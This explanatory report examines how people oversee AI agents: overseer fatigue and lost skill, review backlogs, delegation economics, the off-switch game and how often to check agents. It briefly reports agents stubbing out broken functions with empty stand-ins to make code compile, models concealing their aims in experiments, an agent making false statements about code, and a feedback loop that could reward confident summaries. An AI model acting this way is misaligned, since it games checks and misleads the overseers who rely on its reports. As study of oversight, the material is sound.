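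According to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower when they used four or more. Of those who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

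The survey can't show that oversight caused any of this. People with demanding jobs may be given more AI to oversee and be more tired anyway, and Julie Bedard of BCG told Axios that the problem was affecting people seen as high performers. The question about brain fry also relied on self-diagnosis. To answer yes, a worker had to decide both that she was mentally exhausted and that AI was the reason, and a single episode was enough. In its own summary, BCG says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. It adds that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks, so the effect probably depends a lot on what kind of work is left for the person.

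An eight-month study of a US technology company with 200 employees helps show how the overload builds up. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, regularly watched people at work there and, with Aruna Ranganathan, drew on more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye said that employees took on work that would previously have been someone else's, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several tasks going at once. Some ran multiple agents while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Employees often felt energetic while prompting, but busier and more stretched when they looked back on all their work.

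Ye saw people fill their breaks with prompts, which is better evidence than a questionnaire that relies on their memory. But the study covered only one company and had no similar company without AI for comparison. Ye warned that constant switching can impair judgement and increase errors. This is plausible, but the study documented how people worked and felt and didn't count the mistakes they failed to catch.

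### Losing the skill to intervene

Lost skill takes longer to recover than alertness, which a tired reviewer can regain overnight. Bainbridge described plants in which automatic controls ran the process and an operator stood by to take over. The operator needs skill to take over, but the automation removes the practice that would maintain it.

She used the example of moving a process to a new setting. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He also usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong, and he can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections.

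Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. They also gain it largely by trying things and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The epidemiologist in the earlier example knew that one town's children's ward had closed. A successor who has only ever read agents' reports might not know that wards can close without the data showing it, so she wouldn't think to ask whether one had.

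Bainbridge complained that designers leave the tasks they can't automate to people, and the same thing happens in software. If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user may not have read a prompt all day, and now has to judge the cases that were hardest for the automatic system.

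Reacting slowly matters less in most office work than in a chemical plant. Bainbridge pointed out that a process can shut itself down where that is simple and cheap, whereas an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Someone who suspects that her coding agent has made a mistake can usually stop it and spend an hour finding out what happened, but she still has to know enough to suspect a mistake.

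The evidence that AI is already causing this kind of loss is harder to assess. Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill and memory, and didn't measure the same operators before and after automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking and fading skills. They include early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between parts of the brain. That finding is weak evidence about oversight, because the essay writers weren't supervising an agent and brain connectivity isn't a measure of skill. A more informative study would test how well people do their jobs unaided before and after a long period of working with AI, and compare them with similar people who worked without it.

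### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues connect these problems in a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want a person to assess an agent while it runs. To do this, she has to follow its work, know the subject well enough to spot mistakes and be alert enough to object. Extended work with agents weakens all of these abilities. As agents improve, she needs to step in less often, which leaves her less prepared for the rare cases when she must.

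Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which her decline makes the agents worse, though they don't claim to have observed one. Developers may train an agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve any plan with a confident summary, training will reward confident summaries, which make it even easier to approve a plan without reading it.

The argument is convincing about attention within a single session, where decades of experiments support it. It is weaker on lasting damage, partly because it doesn't separate the effects of overseeing AI from those of delegating work to it. A radiologist who reads every scan herself before looking at the AI's answer is overseeing the AI and still gets plenty of practice, while one who only glances at scans the AI has already read gets much less. Much of the loss of skill probably comes from delegating the work, and a person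 who delegates without checking anything would presumably lose at least as much skill as one who checks.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is still under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. The usage figures for Claude Code suggest that many users have instead adapted by having the agent ask them less often.

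### Breaks, pauses and practice without AI

Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Agents would pause at high-stakes moments to ask overseers questions, such as what assumption an approval rests on. Overseers would also regularly do the underlying work without AI. These remedies come mostly from research on other kinds of automation and on human attention, and they haven't been tested in the paper on people overseeing agents, so the case for each depends on how well the older findings apply to this work.

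Breaks have the most direct support as a remedy for declining vigilance. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement with a half-hour break, and even with an interruption such as a telephone call. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it. Telling observers to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging because many AI products rely only on advice to double-check the output. Rotating overseers between tasks should help for the same reason as breaks, provided the tasks differ enough.

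Rest can only bring people back to how well they perform when fresh. In Anthropic's experiment, fresh testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands, so rested testers would still have approved most of them. For prompts like these, it would probably help more to ask people less often and have them judge something closer to a plan.

Deliberate pauses are meant to counter automation bias and habit more than tiredness. In one version, the overseer records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it can't influence her. This seems likely to work, but she then has to do much of the thinking that the agent was supposed to save her. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Users may also dislike systems designed to make them rely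 on AI less, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence of this. Ye and Ranganathan's study led them to recommend short pauses before major decisions, in which a team looks for a counterargument, but they didn't test these pauses.

The case for practice without AI rests mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning about memory and skill. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice during normal work. An employer who bought AI agents to save labour may not want to pay people to do the same work by hand.

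Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A fake permission prompt avoids part of this problem, since the agent hasn't failed and the command can't run. Telling the user when she missed one would give her the kind of feedback on her performance that reduced the decrement in Mackworth's observers. Planted errors would also make suspicious prompts more frequent, and people in the disk experiment detected a larger share of the signals when signals were more frequent.

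## Machines that run day and night, and the people they wait for

Even a rested, skilled overseer goes home at the end of the day, and an agent that needs her approval then has to stop. Software can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time reviewer works about 40.

### How many hours an agent runs

Suppose a reviewer works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and answers every request at once. Her agent can work for two hours before it needs her approval. With a last approval at five o'clock, it runs from nine until seven, which is ten hours a day, or 50 a week. If the agent could work for 16 hours without approval, the five o'clock approval would last until nine the next morning. The agent would then stop only from Saturday morning to Monday morning, and would run 120 hours a week.

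| Hours the agent can work before it needs approval | Hours it runs in a week |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 8 | 80 |
| 16 | 120 |
| 40 | 144 |
| 64 | 168 |

Each extra hour that a machine can run unattended, up to 16 hours, adds five running hours a week, one for each working day. Beyond 16, each extra hour adds only one running hour a week, because only weekend hours are still idle.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default. How much running time this adds depends on how long the agent worked between interruptions before. An increase from two hours to 18 would raise its running time from 50 hours a week to 122. An increase from five minutes to 45 would raise it only from about 40 hours to 44 if the user was at her desk and answered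 at once, and the main benefit to her would be fewer interruptions. Some users do leave agents running overnight. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m., and that it ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes.

A company can also keep an agent busy without giving up human approval. Three reviewers on consecutive shifts would keep the two-hour agent running for about 120 hours a week, but this would require paying two more salaries. Or one reviewer could leave it eight unrelated tasks in the evening. When one task needed approval, the agent would move on to the next, so it could work until she returned. But each task would have to wait for her approval, and she would have eight requests to review when she arrived.

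### Amdahl's law

Running a machine for more hours helps less if the job can't be finished without a person. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, with agents in place of processors and human thinking as the part they can't share.

Suppose a share *h* of the original work still needs a person, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

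speed-up = 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, ten of which need a person. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.8 hours and the whole job takes 11.8, which is about 8.5 times as fast as before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the person's ten hours would remain, so the job can never be done more than ten times as fast.

By this stage a faster AI makes little difference. Doubling its speed raises the speed-up from 8.5 to 9.2, whereas halving the human share raises it to 14.5. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that each further step towards full automation brings a larger speed-up than the last, so holding back sacrifices more and more speed. With *s* at 50, cutting the human share from 50% to 40% raises the speed-up from 2.0 to 2.4, but cutting it from 10% to nothing raises it from 8.5 to 50. This is a strong argument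 for removing the last human steps, but those may be the steps where a mistake does the most harm, and the formula doesn't account for mistakes.

The human share is often much larger than a tenth. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about chip design, gives the example of a tool that speeds up a fifth of the work by 20 times, making the whole job only 1.235 times as fast. It adds that real projects aren't a single sequence of tasks, so a faster tool may save no time. If a committee reviews designs every Thursday, a design finished on Monday instead of Wednesday is still reviewed on Thursday.

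Amdahl's law also leaves out waiting. The 11.8-hour figure is right only if the person is free whenever the job needs her. If her ten hours are split into ten separate decisions, and each one waits a working day before she gets to it, the job takes two weeks, compared with two and a half if she did all 100 hours of work herself.

The law is too pessimistic in other ways, because it assumes a job of fixed size, and people may use faster tools to do more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions this as Gustafson's law. The epidemiologist could spend the same ten hours choosing her question and judging the answer, while an agent tested the result against hundreds of alternative sets of towns. She wouldn't get her answer any sooner, but she would have better reason to trust it. This works only if she doesn't have to read all the extra tests.

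The law also assumes that plentiful AI work can't make up for scarce human work at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a softer limit for research. If people must do a share *h* of the tasks, unlimited computing power can multiply research capacity by at most

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If people must do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is ten when σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, about 22 when σ is 0.25, and 100 when σ is 0.5. The limit is still finite, but it depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

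### The review queue

If one agent runs 120 hours a week and its reviewer works 40, she has 20 minutes to check each hour of its work, provided she does nothing else. With six agents, she has just over three minutes. If she needs longer, unreviewed work builds up.

Suppose a team's agents propose 30 changes a day and its reviewers can read 25. The backlog grows by five a day, and after 20 working days it holds 100 changes, so a new one waits four days. Faster agents would only lengthen the queue, because the team would still finish 25 changes a day.

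Queues also form when reviewers can keep up on average, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest standard model of a queue, if a reviewer is busy for a share ρ of her time, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review. That is four times as long as a review if she is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times as long if she is busy 95% of the time. A team that wants quick answers therefore has to leave its reviewers some spare time, which a manager may see as waste.

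#### Doubling output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it.

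By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself multiplied the number by about 1.5, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

Pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

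| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People who still reviewed carefully didn't get faster. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging or closing. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Human review was clearly the bottleneck at this company, and delays across all pull requests eased in 2026 only because more of them skipped this kind of review.

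This did not obviously harm the company. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes. These results count somewhat against the view that code is worthless until a person has read it. But the measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands, and He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, because it didn't limit tool budgets and had a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was small and could have been due to chance.

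People may be reading less elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use typically had a review rate about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-generated pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers can look at a change without leaving a comment.

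### From writing code to releasing software

A merged change is useful only if it reaches software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by as much as 180%, while the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and releases rose by 30%.

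The 180% rise in commits includes agents that work unattended, but the 30% rise in releases doesn't, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. Commits also rose more than releases for interactive agents alone, which work alongside a developer.

| Stage | Increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
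| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They fitted it to data on autocomplete, an older kind of tool that only helps people write code, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. By their estimates, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59% if people put in no more effort there. Interactive agents have already exceeded that limit, raising the number of files changed by 187%, because they also help with later stages. The researchers therefore expect the bottleneck to keep moving closer to release as the tools improve.

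The study infers a human bottleneck from the way the gains shrink, without measuring how long people spend reviewing, but the gains could shrink for other reasons. AI may write longer code than a task needs, as the researchers acknowledge, and a developer who finishes twice as many changes may put more of them into each release. The model also assumes that AI output is useless until a person reviews it, so the study's results aren't evidence for that claim.

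Another bottleneck comes after release. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. Letting agents work without approval wouldn't solve either problem.

He and colleagues locate the bottleneck at code review, while Demirer and colleagues find it at several human steps between writing code and releasing it to users. Both could be right, since a company that speeds up review may only move the queue to the next step. Interviewed for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggested that companies move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software.

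### Eleven days in May

One person can supervise far more work when software can do most of the checking. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and its developers had written about 535,000 lines of it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were running. Some wrote code, others looked for bugs, and others fixed them. Sumner read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at standard prices, and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

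The agents made about a quarter of their commits between midnight and 6 a.m., as they would at a steady pace around the clock, but most of those came on a single night. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. No one can read code at that speed, so Sumner was on the loop and relied on Bun's existing tests, which included more than a million checks and worked whichever language Bun was written in. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but not all of it.

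He still had to step in. About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began interfering with one another's unsaved work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced some broken functions with empty stand-ins. The agents wrote most of the code in the first few days, and much of the remaining time went to getting every test to pass on six kinds of computer.

Sumner merged the translated code on 14 May, but Claude Code didn't begin using it until 17 June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which is independent evidence that Anthropic had shipped the new code. On 8 July the new version of Bun itself was still available only as a preview. By then the developers had run 11 rounds of automated security review and fixed 19 known faults that the translation had introduced.

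This is one case, and Sumner is describing his own work. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and nobody tested his estimate of a year. Translation also suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner says the team would never have attempted the translation without AI. If so, Bun is a better example of people using AI to take on more work than of a planned project finishing sooner.

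### Do tireless machines win?

An agent that runs day and night has an advantage over one that stops at seven in the evening, but the extra hours aren't always very useful.

Running agents day and night costs money. Bun's agents cost about $15,000 a day, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months, to roughly $19. Both sums are small next to the cost of engineers' time, so expense is a weak objection to running agents constantly when their output is useful. But an idle agent, unlike an idle employee, costs almost nothing. An epidemiologist who doesn't need her report until Friday loses little if her agent waits for her on Tuesday night.

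The output also has to be useful. If a person must read everything, an agent that works all night only adds to a backlog she already can't clear. Overnight work makes more sense when software can judge the results. Essays and company strategies have no measurable score, but Zhou's team at Nuro gives its night-time agents tasks that do, so an agent can run an experiment, check whether the score improved and try again.

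Some steps take the same time whoever does them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has actually improved an AI model. The epidemiologist has to wait until next winter for that season's hospital admissions data. Such steps limit the speed-up in Amdahl's formula just as human steps do, but taking people out of the loop doesn't shorten them.

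Finally, mistakes build up while nobody is watching. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each hour of making a mistake that ruins everything it does afterwards. It has about a 90% chance of getting through two hours without such a mistake, but only a 44% chance of getting through 16. On average, a 16-hour run produces about 11 hours of useful work, compared with just under two from a two-hour run. Leaving the agent on overnight is worthwhile if lost work is the only harm, although when it does make such a mistake, someone has to find where it went wrong and throw away everything after that point.

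Some mistakes, such as deleting a customer's records or sending a wrong payment, do far more harm than lost work. An agent that makes them at a steady rate will make more than twice as many in 120 hours as in 50.

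## How much to delegate and how often to check

Mistakes build up while an agent runs unattended, so the principal has to choose which decisions to delegate and how often to check the results. Economists have studied the first choice since the 1970s, mostly with managers and employees in mind.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

Suppose a company needs between 0 and 100 new servers, and its manager considers every number in that range equally likely. An AI agent has worked out the right number from the company's traffic, but its developers trained it to avoid outages, so it always orders 20 too many.

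Economists often measure loss by the square of the error, which makes an error of 20 four times as bad as an error of 10. If the delegate's choice is off by a bias *b*, the loss from delegating is *b*². If the principal decides alone, her best choice is the average, and her expected loss is the variance of the situation, *s*². She should therefore delegate if *b*² is smaller than *s*². Here *b* is 20 and *s* is about 29, so the expected loss is 400 if she delegates and 833 if she decides alone. For a situation spread evenly between 0 and 1, she should delegate if *b* is below about 0.29.

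Bengt Holmström, who introduced this problem in 1977, showed that the principal can do better by limiting the delegate's choices. The manager's best limit is 80 servers, which stops the agent's largest excess orders and reduces the expected loss to 293. With the best limit, delegation beats deciding alone for any *b* up to 0.5.

If the manager knew that the agent always ordered 20 too many, she could subtract 20. The rule is more useful when she doesn't know the size or direction of the bias, which is probably the usual case for someone using an AI agent. *b*² then stands for the average squared bias.

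She could instead ask the delegate for advice and decide for herself. But an employee who wanted extra servers would exaggerate, and she would discount what he told her. In this example, he could credibly tell her only whether the company needs more or fewer than ten servers. Her expected loss would be 608, which is higher than if she let him decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice if the conflict of interest is small enough relative to her uncertainty.

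Economists have also found cases in which advice is better than delegation. According to *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a principal can benefit more from a biased junior's advice by hearing it through a senior with the opposite bias. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2016) let the expert choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns only what serves his own interests, whereas one who has to persuade the principal also learns what serves hers.

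Dessein's result depends on the delegate distorting his advice, which may be less of a problem with AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, although flawed training can make them pursue the wrong target and some models have concealed their aims in experiments. If the agent honestly reports how many servers the company needs, the manager can order that number herself. The main reason to let the agent place the order is then to save her time.

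### Formal and real authority

Many users want to delegate work to an agent but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest with the delegate is extreme. The delegate shapes his proposals to avoid a veto, and the principal, who knows less, may reject good ones. An AI agent trained on users' approvals would have a similar incentive to shape its proposals.

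A veto may also give her less control than it seems to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a principal knows little about the options and her subordinate's interests are similar enough to hers, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, because she might choose something worse herself. He then has real authority even though she could overrule him. A principal with too many decisions to make is often in this position. Approving by habit can therefore be a lapse of attention, but it can also be a sensible response to having too little time.

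In their model, the principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds his preferred project with probability *e*. Her own preferred project is worth *B* to her, and his is worth a fraction α of that on average. If she keeps formal authority, her expected benefit before the cost of her own effort is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose *E* is 20%, *e* is 90% and α is 80%. She gets 77.6% of *B* if she keeps formal authority and 74% if she gives it up. The difference is small because she would approve most of his proposals anyway.

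Giving up formal authority can still be worthwhile if it makes the subordinate work harder. An employee has more reason to look for good projects if nobody can overrule him, and Aghion and Tirole consider this a main benefit of delegation. It's hard to see why this would apply to an AI agent, which presumably doesn't work less hard because a person might reject its proposal. Aghion and Tirole's point about overload does apply to anyone running several agents.

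### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an AI that is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a person. The AI can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or veto it by switching the AI off. If the action is worth *U* and she always judges correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), since she allows good actions and stops bad ones. Acting is worth the average of *U*, and switching off is worth zero, so the AI can't do better than wait.

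Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. On average, acting is worth 2, and waiting for her decision is worth 6 if she never makes a mistake. If she misjudges actions with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting only if ε is below 40%. If the AI is right to be 95% sure that the action is good, her veto is worth having only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. When errors in both directions are equally harmful, waiting is better only if she is wrong less often than the AI. The override formula gives the same answer for a reviewer who is equally accurate on good and bad proposals.

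One kind of error may do far more harm than the other, as in the earlier fraud example. If the bad outcome means a loss of 100 instead of 10, and the AI's confidence is still 95%, the veto is worth having as long as she is wrong less than about a third of the time.

In this model, overconfidence is also dangerous, because an AI that is certain an action is good expects no benefit from letting anyone stop it, even if the AI is wrong.

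*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who sometimes gives the wrong order. A robot that works out her preferences from all her orders can do better than one that follows each order literally, because it can recognise some of her mistakes. But it may misjudge her if it doesn't know about something she cares about. An agent that had seen the epidemiologist select towns by income and air quality might treat her order to drop a well-matched town as a mistake, when she wanted it dropped because its children's ward had closed. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but lean towards obeying them.

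### How often to check

The principal also has to decide how long an agent should work before someone reviews it. Suppose each step is right with probability *r*, and one wrong step ruins the whole stretch of work since the last review. After every *m* steps, a person reviews the stretch, at a cost equal to *c* steps of work. The review catches every mistake, and the agent redoes any stretch that contains one. A stretch is free of mistakes with probability *r*^*m*, so it takes 1/*r*^*m* attempts on average, and each attempt costs *m* + *c*. Dividing by the *m* steps gives

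cost per correct step = (1 + *c*/*m*)/*r*^*m*

Frequent reviews raise the numerator, and long stretches between reviews shrink the denominator. The table shows the cost when one review costs as much as 20 steps.

| Steps between reviews | Cost per correct step at *r* = 0.99 | Cost per correct step at *r* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 132 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
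| 500 | 158 | 1.7 |

If a check takes as long as 20 steps of work, the best interval between checks is about 36 steps when each step is 99% reliable and about 132 when each is 99.9% reliable. The best interval *m* satisfies *m*(*m* + *c*) = *c*/(−ln *r*), where *c* is the length of a check in steps and *r* is the reliability of each step. When mistakes are rare, *m* is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the error rate. In this example, making mistakes ten times rarer lengthens the best interval less than fourfold.

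In this model, approving every step carries a very large penalty with either agent. Checking too rarely carries a small penalty with the better agent but a severe one with the worse agent, so someone unsure of her agent's reliability should probably check more often than her best guess suggests.

The assumption that reviews catch everything is unrealistic, given how many errors the doctors and software testers in earlier sections missed. If the reviewer catches only half of the faulty stretches, then at 99% reliability, about 18% of the 36-step stretches she accepts contain a mistake, compared with about 5% of ten-step stretches. Longer stretches also take longer to read. If reading takes half as long as doing the work, on top of the fixed 20 steps, the best interval falls from 36 steps to about 30. But an agent can often keep the work it did before a mistake, so longer stretches waste less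 work than the formula implies.

The formula also includes only lost work, so it doesn't help in deciding when to check an agent that might email a customer or delete a database. A checkpoint just before such an action makes more sense, however few steps the agent has taken.

### Time horizons

To use the formula, a principal needs to know how reliable her agent is. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, however long the agent takes.

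In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks aren't long enough. Its first estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR has since revised its tasks and figures, but the gap shows how much the time horizon depends on the success rate chosen.

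If mistakes came at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which suggests that the model failed on some short tasks, probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Someone who relied on the 50% figure would overestimate the model's reliability on short tasks.

To turn these horizons into review intervals, count each minute of skilled human work as one step, and suppose that a review takes 20 minutes and costs as much as 20 steps. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 then implies a review after every 82 minutes' worth of work, and its 80% horizon implies one after every 40. With a 16-hour horizon, the interval rises to about 2.6 hours. It would be longer still if the agent's work were much cheaper than the reviewer's time. For example, if the 20-minute review cost as much as 200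 minutes' worth of the agent's work, the best interval with a 16-hour horizon would be about seven hours.

These intervals are much shorter than the 50% horizons, because an agent that works to its 50% horizon fails half the time. They also grow more slowly. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. By the square-root rule, the best interval would double about every eight months.

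The intervals are probably too long for most real work. Software can score the results of METR's tasks, and mistakes on them harm nobody. An agent in a company also has to cope with unclear instructions and unfamiliar systems.

### Checking more after a mistake

Checking an agent at fixed intervals makes sense only if its mistakes are equally likely at any time, but they may come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a file in the wrong place, although its search had already found the correct location. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen that step in the code. An agent that relies on its own false statement may make further mistakes.

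One study tested whether past mistakes help predict later ones, using 163 sessions from coding agents and 950 runs from a benchmark in which agents faced conflicting goals. In both datasets, a model that took account of recent mistakes predicted new ones better than a similar model that ignored them. The study describes its analysis as exploratory, and the coding sessions set aside for testing contained only 52 mistakes.

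They then modelled a supervisor who can work with the AI or let it run alone. Each mistake makes another more likely for a while, and checking weakens this effect. The supervisor's time and each handover reduce the reward. In a simulation, a policy that learned from rewards when to switch did better than leaving either the AI or the supervisor in charge throughout. The policy took control back sooner after a cluster of mistakes and returned it more readily after a quiet period.

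The best amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. In simulations that started with the AI in charge, the person was in control 46% of the time in the main version, 0.9% when mistakes were half as contagious, and 74% when they were 1.5 times as contagious. Raising the fixed cost of the person's time from 0.75 to 1.25 times its main value reduced the person's share of the time in control from 76% to 14%.

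These percentages come from an artificial project, so a company can't use them to decide how much supervision it needs. The supervisor in the model also notices every mistake promptly, which a person who is looking elsewhere often won't do. The advice to look more closely after an agent makes a mistake still seems sound, because it takes little effort and relies only on mistakes tending to cluster. A fixed schedule of reviews would make that advice hard to follow. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and a supervisor could combine the last two by reviewing at regular intervals and whenever something goes wrong.

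### What experienced users do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence on how people supervise agents, from a period when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

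In Anthropic's interpretation, users move from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they watch and step in when necessary. This fits both the check-interval formula, in which approving every step takes a lot of effort, and the model in which a supervisor takes back control when something goes wrong.

But the higher interruption rate isn't strong evidence of careful supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same figures more sceptically, pointing out that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. About 91% of their turns still run without an interruption. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. And many interruptions aren't made to catch a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons,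 about 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions could reduce the need for scheduled reviews if Claude asks them at the right moments. Anthropic concedes that it may not, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

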